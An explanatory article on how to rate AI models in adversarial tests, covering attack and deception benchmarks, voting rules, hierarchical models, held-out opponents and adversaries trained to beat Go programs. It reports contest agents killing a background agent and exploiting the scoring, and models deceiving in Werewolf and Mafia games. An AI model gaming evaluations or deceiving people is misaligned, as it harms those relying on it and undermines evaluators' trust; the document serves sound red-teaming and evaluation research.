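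A real attacker usually knows which system it is attacking. Anyone targeting Defender 3 would use the second strategy and succeed 63% of the time, while the best rate against Defender 2 is 22%. For this kind of threat, each defender's worst result is more informative than its equilibrium rating. (The 22% and 17% come from few conversations, but even if Defender 3 did slightly worse than Defender 2 against the first strategy, the equilibrium would ignore the 63%.)

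### Game Arena's Werewolf rating

At least one public leaderboard already uses an equilibrium rating for a game of deception. Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, added Werewolf in February 2026. The first Werewolf leaderboard, evaluated on 22 January, listed each model's rank, equilibrium rating and average cost per game. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top two places. Kelly presents the game as a secure environment for safety research, because models have to detect manipulation as villagers and deceive others as werewolves. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) puts more emphasis on testing the communication and teamwork that companies want from AI agents.

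Kelly refers readers to Kaggle for details of the method. The leaderboard has no column for the equilibrium weights, so it doesn't show which opponents the ratings depend on. It also gives each model one rating for both roles, so a high rating could come from lying well, from catching liars or from being fairly good at both.

The full set of Werewolf games that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published contained no cycles, so one model must have come out ahead of all the others. Nash averaging would put all its weight on that model and rate every model by its results against that one alone. Smaller samples contained cycles by chance. A false cycle among the leading models would have spread the weight across them and tied their ratings, so a smaller tournament could have produced quite different equilibrium ratings for the same models.

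## Voting rules and hierarchical statistical models

An equilibrium rating can depend only on the results against a single opponent. Voting rules and hierarchical statistical models use the results against every opponent, but weight opponents differently than Elo does.

### Opponents as voters

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election. Each task or game is a voter that ranks the models, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Only the order of the models on each task matters, so scores from different tasks don't need a common scale. In an attack test, each attacker can be a voter that ranks the defenders by how many of its attacks they stop.

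Suppose 11 attackers face three defenders, A, B and C. The defenders rank A, B, C against five of the attackers; B, C, A against four; and C, A, B against two. If each attacker counts as one vote, A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 9 to 2, and C beats A by 6 to 5, so the majority results form a cycle.

In each vote, the Borda count gives a defender one point for every defender placed below it. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals a defender beats head to head. Ranked pairs works through the head-to-head majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle. Here it keeps B over C and A over B, then drops C over A.

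The table shows the three rankings, before and after adding C2, a clone of C that comes just below C in every vote.

| | Borda | Copeland | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B 13, A 12, C 8 | All tie with 1 | A, B, C |
| With C2 | B 22, C 19, A 17, C2 8 | B and C 2, A and C2 1 | A, B, C, C2 |

Adding the clone moves C above A under Borda and drops A from joint first to joint last under Copeland. Ranked pairs keeps the original order. Lanctot and colleagues list it, along with maximal lotteries, among the rules that resist clones. A balanced Bradley-Terry fit ranks competitors as Borda does, so clones can change its ranking too.

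If Borda ranks the same model first on two separate sets of tasks, it also ranks that model first on the combined set. Copeland and ranked pairs don't guarantee this, but unlike Borda, they always put a model first if it beats every other model head to head. No rule can guarantee both properties unless it leaves some choices to chance, as maximal lotteries do.

### Redundancy or legitimate weight

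Clone-resistant voting rules such as ranked pairs protect a ranking against copies of the models being ranked, but not against copies of the voters, which in an attack test are the opponents. One lab's attackers can therefore still dominate the ranking. Suppose a lab enters four more versions of an attacker whose results give the order B, C, A. B now beats A by 8 votes to 7, and A drops from first to last under ranked pairs.

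Researchers disagree about whether redundant copies of a task should affect the results. Balduzzi and colleagues' first requirement is that copies of a task or an agent make no difference. They argue that two hundred tasks that look different may all test one skill. Lanctot and colleagues reject this requirement for tasks because they think the evaluator should control how much each task counts, and a method that ignores copies gives the evaluator no way to make one task count more than another.

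They support this with results from Nash averaging, which gave weight to only four games when they used it to rank eight programs on 54 Atari games. When they added a human and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only one was the same as before. On AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight kinds of task, Nash averaging put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first. As a result, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 beat every other model head to head when each task counted as one vote.

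These are problems with Nash averaging, and another method might ignore copies with fewer drawbacks. But the Atari data suggest that protection against exact copies helps little in practice, since no two of the 54 games put the eight programs in the same order and there were therefore no exact copies to ignore. It is harder to decide how to treat attackers whose results are only similar. The results alone aren't enough to decide this, because two attackers that do equally well against this year's defenders may use different tricks, and next year's defenders may block only one of them.

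### Voting rules with few results

Lanctot and colleagues compared voting rules with Elo on 31,049 online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game. They ranked the players using about 28,000 games, then counted how many pairs of players finished in the opposite order in the other 3,000. Over 50 random splits, Copeland had the lowest error and clearly beat Elo, while Borda was clearly worse than Elo. They didn't test the ranked pairs method. The 52,958 human players averaged only about four games each, so the result is encouraging for Copeland in large games with little data. The result doesn't show how a ranking holds up against a new kind of opponent.

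*Active Evaluation of General Agents* compares 17 methods by how quickly they rank agents in the right order. In each round, a method receives the scores of two agents on one task and updates its ranking. The table gives the percentage of agent pairs in the wrong order, averaged over 10,000 rounds. Each experiment has eight agents.

| Method | Synthetic data, 50 similar tasks | 57 Atari games |
|---|---|---|
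| Average score | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Copeland | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Ranked pairs | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Maximal lotteries | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Nash averaging | 8.8 | 10.6 (online version) |

Elo did well in both experiments. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which adjusts ratings to reduce the number of pairwise disagreements with the votes, did best on Atari. The Atari data have no known true order, so the researchers used the ranking that disagreed least with the 57 games as the right answer. That gave Soft Condorcet Optimization an advantage, because it tries to find something close to that ranking.

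The conditions in this part of the study also suited Elo, which received random pairs of agents on random tasks, with no clones added. Ranked pairs had about twice Elo's error on the synthetic data and nearly the same error on Atari. That seems a small loss of accuracy in exchange for protection against clones, at least where an evaluator expects several entries from one developer.

### Grouping opponents by family

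A hierarchical model deals with repeated opponents directly. It assumes that results against attackers from one family have something in common, so ten versions of one model provide less evidence than ten unrelated models. In an attack test, it adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ stops } j)}{1-P(i \text{ stops } j)} = d_i - a_j + b_{i,g(j)}, \qquad b_{i,g} \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

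As before, $d_i$ and $a_j$ are the scores of defender $i$ and attacker $j$. The family of attacker $j$ is $g(j)$, and $b_{i,g}$ is how much better or worse defender $i$ does against family $g$ than the scores alone predict. These family effects follow a bell curve around zero with variance $\tau^2$. (In a tournament where any model can meet any other, the formula also subtracts $b_{j,g(i)}$, so that the two sides' chances add up to 100%.)

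Suppose family $g$ has $n_g$ attackers, and $y_g$ is the defender's average log-odds against them after allowing for their strength. Individual results vary around the family's value with variance $s^2$, because versions differ and luck plays a part. The defender's score is then a weighted average over families:

$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_g w_g\,y_g}{\sum_g w_g}, \qquad w_g = \frac{1}{\tau^2 + s^2/n_g}$$

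Adding versions reduces $s^2/n_g$ but not $\tau^2$, so a family's weight can never exceed $1/\tau^2$, however many versions enter.

The model also estimates how the defender does against each family:

$$\hat d + \lambda_g\,(y_g - \hat d), \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n_g}$$

A hierarchical model pulls each family's result towards the overall average, which statisticians call partial pooling. The pull is strongest for families with few attackers, because their results are the noisiest.

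Grouping only the attackers' scores $a_j$ would steady the estimates for attackers with few matches, but a balanced fit would still rank defenders by the average share of attacks they stop.

### A worked example

Suppose ten attackers come from lab X and one each from labs Y and Z, all equally strong overall. The table gives the share of attacks that each of two defenders stops and two estimates of each defender's overall resistance. The flat estimate averages the log-odds over all 12 attackers, and the hierarchical estimate uses $\tau^2 = 0.75$ and $s^2 = 0.25$.

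| | Lab X (10 attackers) | Lab Y (1) | Lab Z (1) | Flat estimate | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender P | 80% | 40% | 40% | 75% | 57% |
| Defender Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Lab X has a weight of 1/(0.75 + 0.025) = 1.29 and the other two labs have a weight of 1 each, so X's share of the total weight falls from 83% in the flat estimate to 39%. In log-odds, P scores 1.39 against X and −0.41 against Y and Z. Its overall score is therefore 0.39 × 1.39 − 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.30, which corresponds to 57%, and Q now ranks first.

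Partial pooling moves P's estimated resistance to lab Y's attacks from 40% to 44%. The estimate for lab X's attacks moves only from 80% to 79%, because it comes from ten attackers.

The hierarchical estimate is also much less certain. With these variances, the 95% interval for P is 69% to 80% under the flat model and 31% to 80% under the hierarchical one. The 12 attackers provide about as much evidence as 3.3 attackers from separate labs, so Q's lead over P is far from established. The uncertainty would shrink with attackers from other labs, but hardly at all with more versions from lab X.

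Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the flat estimate of 75% for P, while a very large value weights every lab equally and gives 55%. Evaluators normally estimate $\tau$ from the data, but three labs provide little information about how much labs differ, so the result would depend heavily on the evaluator's prior assumption.

### Tests of hierarchical models

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute recommend hierarchical models for AI evaluations, particularly those with fewer than 20 data points. They warn that flat models exaggerate effects and give overconfident conclusions, and they mention model families and developers as possible groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler ways to measure uncertainty. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical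 estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups.

These results support partial pooling on benchmarks, where the groups are usually sets of related questions. *HiBayES* provides software for such models, but an evaluator would still have to decide how to group the opponents. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model, but its extra parameters describe the people who made the comparisons and are meant to reduce overfitting.

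On Chatbot Arena data, the family correction of Bakshi and colleagues reduced the prediction error on held-back votes by only about 0.1%, which is close to a null result. Their correction isn't equivalent to the family term above, because it makes votes between models in the same family more lopsided, while the family term lets a model do unusually well or badly against another family.

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, let the data determine which models are related. They fitted 30 versions of a rating model to 1.37 million comparisons of 129 models from Chatbot Arena. Some versions included correlations between models' performances, which changes the log-odds to

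$$\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{s_{ij}}}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a model's average performance and $s_{ij}$ is the variance of the difference between two models' performances. Two models that do well and badly on the same occasions have a small $s_{ij}$, so even a small lead in average performance gives a high win rate. This has the same form as Bakshi and colleagues' multiplier but doesn't require defining the families.

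Including correlations changed the rankings more than any other feature, although the top models' positions stayed stable. The large improvement in fit came from handling ties better. So the choice of statistical model changed the lower ranks, but there was little evidence that the new order was more accurate.

The most direct test would be to leave out a whole family of opponents and predict how models would do against it, but none of these results come from such a test. The worked example shows how the hierarchical and flat models could differ on one. For one attacker from a fourth lab, the hierarchical model predicts with 95% confidence that P will stop between 13% and 93% of attacks. The flat model predicts 52% to 89%, which already excludes P's results against labs Y and Z. The hierarchical range is almost useless as a forecast, but it accurately reflects how little we can infer about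 a fourth lab from three. In a pool like He and colleagues', where switching between groups of opponents moved ratings by only 8 points on average, $\tau$ would be small and the two models would make nearly the same predictions.

### Several numbers per competitor

A family term needs a list of families. Other models give each competitor extra numbers and let the results show who does well against whom. The multidimensional Elo of Balduzzi and colleagues keeps the ordinary rating $r_i$ and, in its simplest form, adds two numbers, $x_i$ and $y_i$:

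$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = r_i - r_j + x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

The extra numbers place each competitor at a point on a plane. When ratings are equal, a competitor is favoured against those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. Three competitors spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle. The size of the circle determines how lopsided their matches are.

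For the two AlphaGo versions and Zen, this model gives the right favourite in all three pairings, including the two that Elo got wrong.

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version over policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version over Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen over value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

These "predictions" are for the same results the researchers used to fit the model. The model uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight Go programs, to describe 28 pairings, so a close match is unsurprising.

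Tang and colleagues tested a version of multidimensional Elo, which gives each competitor more than one number, on matches not yet used to fit its ratings. It beat plain Elo on only three of their eight datasets: chess, Go and the card game Hearthstone. It beat every other method only on Hearthstone, where its average error was 0.6847 against Elo's 0.6898. The Hearthstone dataset had 27 competitors with about 4,600 games each. Lanctot and colleagues point out that multidimensional Elo doesn't solve the clone problem, because copies can still change its ratings.

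*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* describes a statistical model fitted to about 38,000 matches among 57 language models in 30 two-player games, including some matches with people. The statistical model first predicts whether a match will end early, because of a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then predicts who wins if it doesn't. Both predictions use the same small set of skills, which describe both the language models and the games. Separating early endings from wins is useful because a language model can rise on an ordinary leaderboard by meeting opponents that often forfeit. But 57 language models can form 1,596 pairs, so each pair played less than one match per game on average. Nearly every prediction for a particular pair therefore relies on the assumption that the skills carry over between games.

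For deception, a formula with one number per role may work better. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, studied a small version of Mafia. A detective knows who the mafioso is, and the two try to persuade the one remaining villager. The log-odds that the mafioso wins are

$$v\,(m - d)$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and $v$ is how strongly the villager responds to the difference.

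They played 100 games with each of 140 combinations of ten models, then repeatedly fitted the formula to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the 0.0312 from always predicting 50%. The typical error fell from about 18 percentage points to about 9, and part of the remaining error is due to chance in the 100 games. A constant 50% is easy to beat, so this comparison doesn't show how much the villager's number $v$ improves on a purely additive formula. The models in the held-out combinations also appeared elsewhere in the data, so this wasn't a test on new opponents.

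If the formula is right, it shows exactly how the pool affects a deception rating. As villager, Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso in 85.7% of its games, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 50.6%, which is about chance. In a pool of villagers like Claude Sonnet 4, all deceivers would win about half their games and look equally skilled. Better villagers would widen the gaps between deceivers without changing their order, as long as $v$ is positive.

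### Choosing the groups

In the worked example, grouping attackers by lab gave P a resistance of 57%. If labs Y and Z had both built their attackers from the same open model, an evaluator might group by base model instead. The two attackers would then form one family, and P's estimate would rise to 63%. Grouping by type of attack could change it again. An evaluator may be able to tell from the data that two attackers get similar results, but not which kind of similarity matters for a deployed system.

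The flat estimate can be right. If lab X's models carried out ten of every twelve real attacks, P would stop about 73% of real attacks and Q would stop 70%. The ten versions would then be a fair sample of the threat, and reducing their weight would make the ranking less useful. An evaluator worried about attackers from labs that don't exist yet has more reason to count each lab about equally.

The same choice arises when a leaderboard combines different tasks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) defines a model's overall chance of beating another as a weighted average of its chances in each category. Giving each model a single Bradley-Terry score may not reproduce those averages for every pair. If one model beats another in 70% of coding comparisons but only 40% of writing comparisons, it wins 55% overall when the categories count equally, and 47.5% when writing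 counts three times as much. More votes would make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise, but the evaluator would still have to decide how much writing should count.

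## Fixed, held-out and purpose-built opponents

Reweighting results can't show how a model would do against an opponent it hasn't faced. In the previous section's example, results against three labs' attackers gave a forecast of between 13% and 93% for a fourth lab's attacker. Narrowing that range requires matches against more opponents, and the evaluator has to choose which ones to add.

### Opponents with frozen ratings

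One option is to keep the same anchor opponents from one test to the next. In the annual Tsinghua University Agent Competition, people write programs to play a new game. For *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,920 of these programs from 12 past games and froze the programs and their ratings. Seven AI systems then wrote their own programs and tried to climb each game's ladder.

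A new program plays the whole pool for its game, and its rating $\hat r$ is the solution of

$$\sum_m p(\hat r, r_{j(m)}) + p(\hat r, \bar r) = \sum_m s_m + \tfrac12$$

Here $p$ is Elo's expected score, $r_{j(m)}$ is the frozen rating of the opponent in match $m$, $s_m$ is the result (1, ½ or 0) and $\bar r$ is the pool's average rating. This is a Bradley-Terry fit with the opponents' ratings held fixed, plus one imaginary draw against an average opponent. The imaginary draw keeps the rating finite for a program that wins every match.

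Since the opponents' ratings never change, a new program can't change another program's rating, and results from different months stay on one scale. A program's rating still depends on which programs are in the pool. Some contestants had submitted several related versions, so the frozen pools contain near-copies.

Yang and colleagues warn that a program ranked first on a ladder might not beat the human leader head to head, and that their results don't measure performance against unseen opponents. Each AI system could test its program against the full pool up to 16 times and revise it after each result, and its best score from those tests became its final score.

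Anchors can't measure how strong new competitors are once those competitors beat them all. In a maze game called Rollman, all seven AI systems reached first place, with ratings from 534 to 1010. Each run stopped as soon as it reached first place, so that spread partly reflects how far each program happened to overshoot the rating it needed. With a perfect record, the rating depends only on the pool and the number of matches. If all the opponents had the same rating, 100 straight wins would put a program 921 points above them, and 1,000 straight wins about 1,320 above, whatever its real strength.

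Anchors become less informative well before that. If a model wins 50% of 100 matches against an anchor, its rating has a standard error of about 35 Elo points. If it wins 99%, the standard error is about 175, and reducing it to 35 would take about 2,500 matches. It therefore makes sense to add stronger anchors while the old ones still win some matches, and to have the old and new anchors play each other so that their ratings are on the same scale.

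An anchor that plays perfectly never has this problem. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two edges of a board. Each pair of snapshots of these networks played 1,024 games. The best snapshots also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and matched it. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so a rating of −500 means 500 points below perfect play on that board.

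The weaker networks' distance from zero still relies on additivity, because only the best ones played MoHex. The bigger obstacle is that nobody has a perfect liar or attacker to use as the zero point, so safety tests have to use ordinary models as anchors. Models with public weights are preferable because evaluators can keep running them after the developer stops offering them.

### Opponents that developers haven't seen

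Developers can tune a model to beat familiar anchors, so some evaluators keep part of the opponent pool secret. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes a test suite in which the tested agents share a simulated world with a background population of agents they did not encounter in training. The tested agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

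*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that used this suite to test cooperation. Teams prepared with 22 public scenarios, and the organisers ranked 23 teams on 51 held-out ones. The winning team used hand-written rules for each of the four game worlds. In one world, its agents began with a fixed sequence of moves and treated any neighbour that didn't perform it as an outsider. Two agents from a team the organisers don't name killed the only background agent and then split its territory.

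 Teams that scored highly often left the background agents with poor scores.

Hiding the opponents therefore didn't stop teams from exploiting the scoring. The organisers concluded that the held-out scenarios may have been too similar to the public ones. Teams had also received scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios during a ten-day practice phase and could adjust their entries in response.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, re-analysed the results using labels for the cooperative skills each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. The top entries did especially well in scenarios that required none of these skills, and some lower-ranked entries appeared better at reciprocity and at following conventions. The estimates are rough because some skills were required in only a few scenarios, but they suggest that a pool with more scenarios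 requiring cooperation could have produced a different ranking.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later contest that allows a direct comparison of two sets of opponents. In it, 25 teams built agents around the same small language model, Gemma 2. The agents haggled, organised strikes and negotiated alliances. They first played alongside held-out agents written by the organisers. The top five and a baseline called the rational agent then played with one another.

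| Agent | Elo with organisers' agents | Elo among finalists | Order among these six |
|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 | 1st, then 6th |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 | 2nd, then 2nd |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 | 3rd, then 4th |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 | 4th, then 1st |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 | 5th, then 3rd |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 | 6th, then 5th |

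The first-stage leader fell to last place in the second stage, below the baseline, and the agent that had placed fourth won. Three voting rules applied to the finalists' games gave the same top three but put the former leader fourth, so its fall to last place depends partly on the rating method. Only 26 points separated the top five in the first stage, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when differences are that small. Noise could explain much of the reshuffling, though the former leader finished 128 points behind the winner.

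Several teams also told the organisers that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that those teams may have overfitted their agents to the public scenarios. A safety evaluator could check for this by publishing results against public and held-out opponents separately.

### Opponents trained to beat one model

Even a secret pool contains only opponents that somebody thought to include, so another approach is to train an opponent specifically to beat the model under test. The best-known example comes from Go, where programs had been stronger than human champions for years.

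Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the whole ring. Trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a version strong enough to beat any human.

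The adversary beat KataGo but was otherwise a poor player and lost to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. This cycle is far more lopsided than any in the language-model tournaments.

Neither average win rate nor Nash averaging clearly shows KataGo's weakness against the adversary. If KataGo beat 49 opponents every time and won 3% of its games against the adversary, its average win rate would still be 98%. Nash averaging over KataGo, the adversary and the amateur would give all three the same rating, as it does whenever each of three players beats one of the others and loses to the other.

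Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to add ring positions to its training games. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but after the researchers trained it further against that program, it won 92% of games. This extra training used 8% as much computing as the defence. They also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

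For the second defence, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender won most games against each attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, then beat it in 81% of games, although the attacker won less often when the defender searched more positions before each move. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and ring attacks still beat it.

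An evaluator who tested the nine-round defender only against the attackers from its own training would have called it nearly secure. To avoid the same mistake in a deception or attack test, an evaluator can train a new opponent after the developer has finished the defence.

### Measuring the worst case

A trained opponent gives an estimate of a model's worst-case performance,

$$w_i = \min_j P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

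where $j$ ranges over every opponent that the threat model allows. Adding weak opponents or clones can't change this minimum, and one strong opponent is enough to lower it. KataGo's worst case at the tested settings was therefore no better than about 3%.

Nobody can try every opponent, so the worst result found is only an upper limit on $w_i$. Wang and colleagues make the same point about exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent gains compared with perfect play on both sides. Researchers can calculate it exactly for some small games but not for Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail just because the attacker was poor.

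In the nine-round experiment, for example, the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the defenders they were trained to beat, which made those defenders look stronger. The final attacker then beat all of them, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training.

Evaluators should report a worst-case score with the attacker's resources, such as its computing budget, number of attempts and access to the model. To compare two models, they must train a new attacker against each one with the same budget, because an attacker built for one model may miss an equally serious weakness in the other. Tseng and colleagues also measure how much effort a successful attack takes, which helps compare models when all of them eventually fail.

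Reporting only the most successful of many attackers also exaggerates a model's vulnerability. Suppose 20 attackers each have a true success rate of 10% and make 50 attempts each. The most successful will typically score about 18% through luck alone. Testing that attacker again and reporting only the new results removes this bias.

### A reporting format

These methods measure different things, so an evaluator can report their results side by side instead of merging them into one rating. The invented attack test below has three defenders. Attackers X1, X2 and X3 come from one lab, Y1 comes from another, and the held-out attacker comes from a third. For the last column, a new attacker is trained against each defender with the same budget. Each entry is the percentage of 200 attacks that the defender stopped.

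| | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y1 | Held-out | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 94 | 92 | 96 | 50 | 52 | 12 |
| Defender B | 80 | 82 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 35 |
| Defender C | 66 | 68 | 70 | 74 | 77 | 20 |

If attackers make different numbers of attempts, each entry needs its own attempt count. The next table gives the defenders' averages and ranking for each pool, treating two defenders as tied if the gap between their averages is less than twice its standard error.

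| Pool | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public attackers, equal weight | 83 | 79 | 69.5 | A, B, C |
| Two public labs, equal weight | 72 | 78 | 71 | B, then A and C tied |
| Public attackers without lab X | 50 | 76 | 74 | B and C tied, then A |
| Public attackers without lab Y | 94 | 80 | 68 | A, B, C |
| Held-out attacker | 52 | 74 | 77 | B and C tied, then A |
| Trained attackers | 12 | 35 | 20 | B, C, A |

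A leads only when lab X's attackers dominate the pool, as they do in the first row, so a leaderboard based on that row alone would put A on top. B is first or tied for first in every pool without those attackers. Ranking first doesn't make B safe, because it still fails against its trained attacker in 65% of attempts.

In a tournament where any model can play any other, leaving out a family removes its models from both the ranking and the pool, so the comparison should cover only the remaining models. If X1 is an anchor from last year's test, its column also allows a comparison over time, as long as the attacker's settings and the judge haven't changed.
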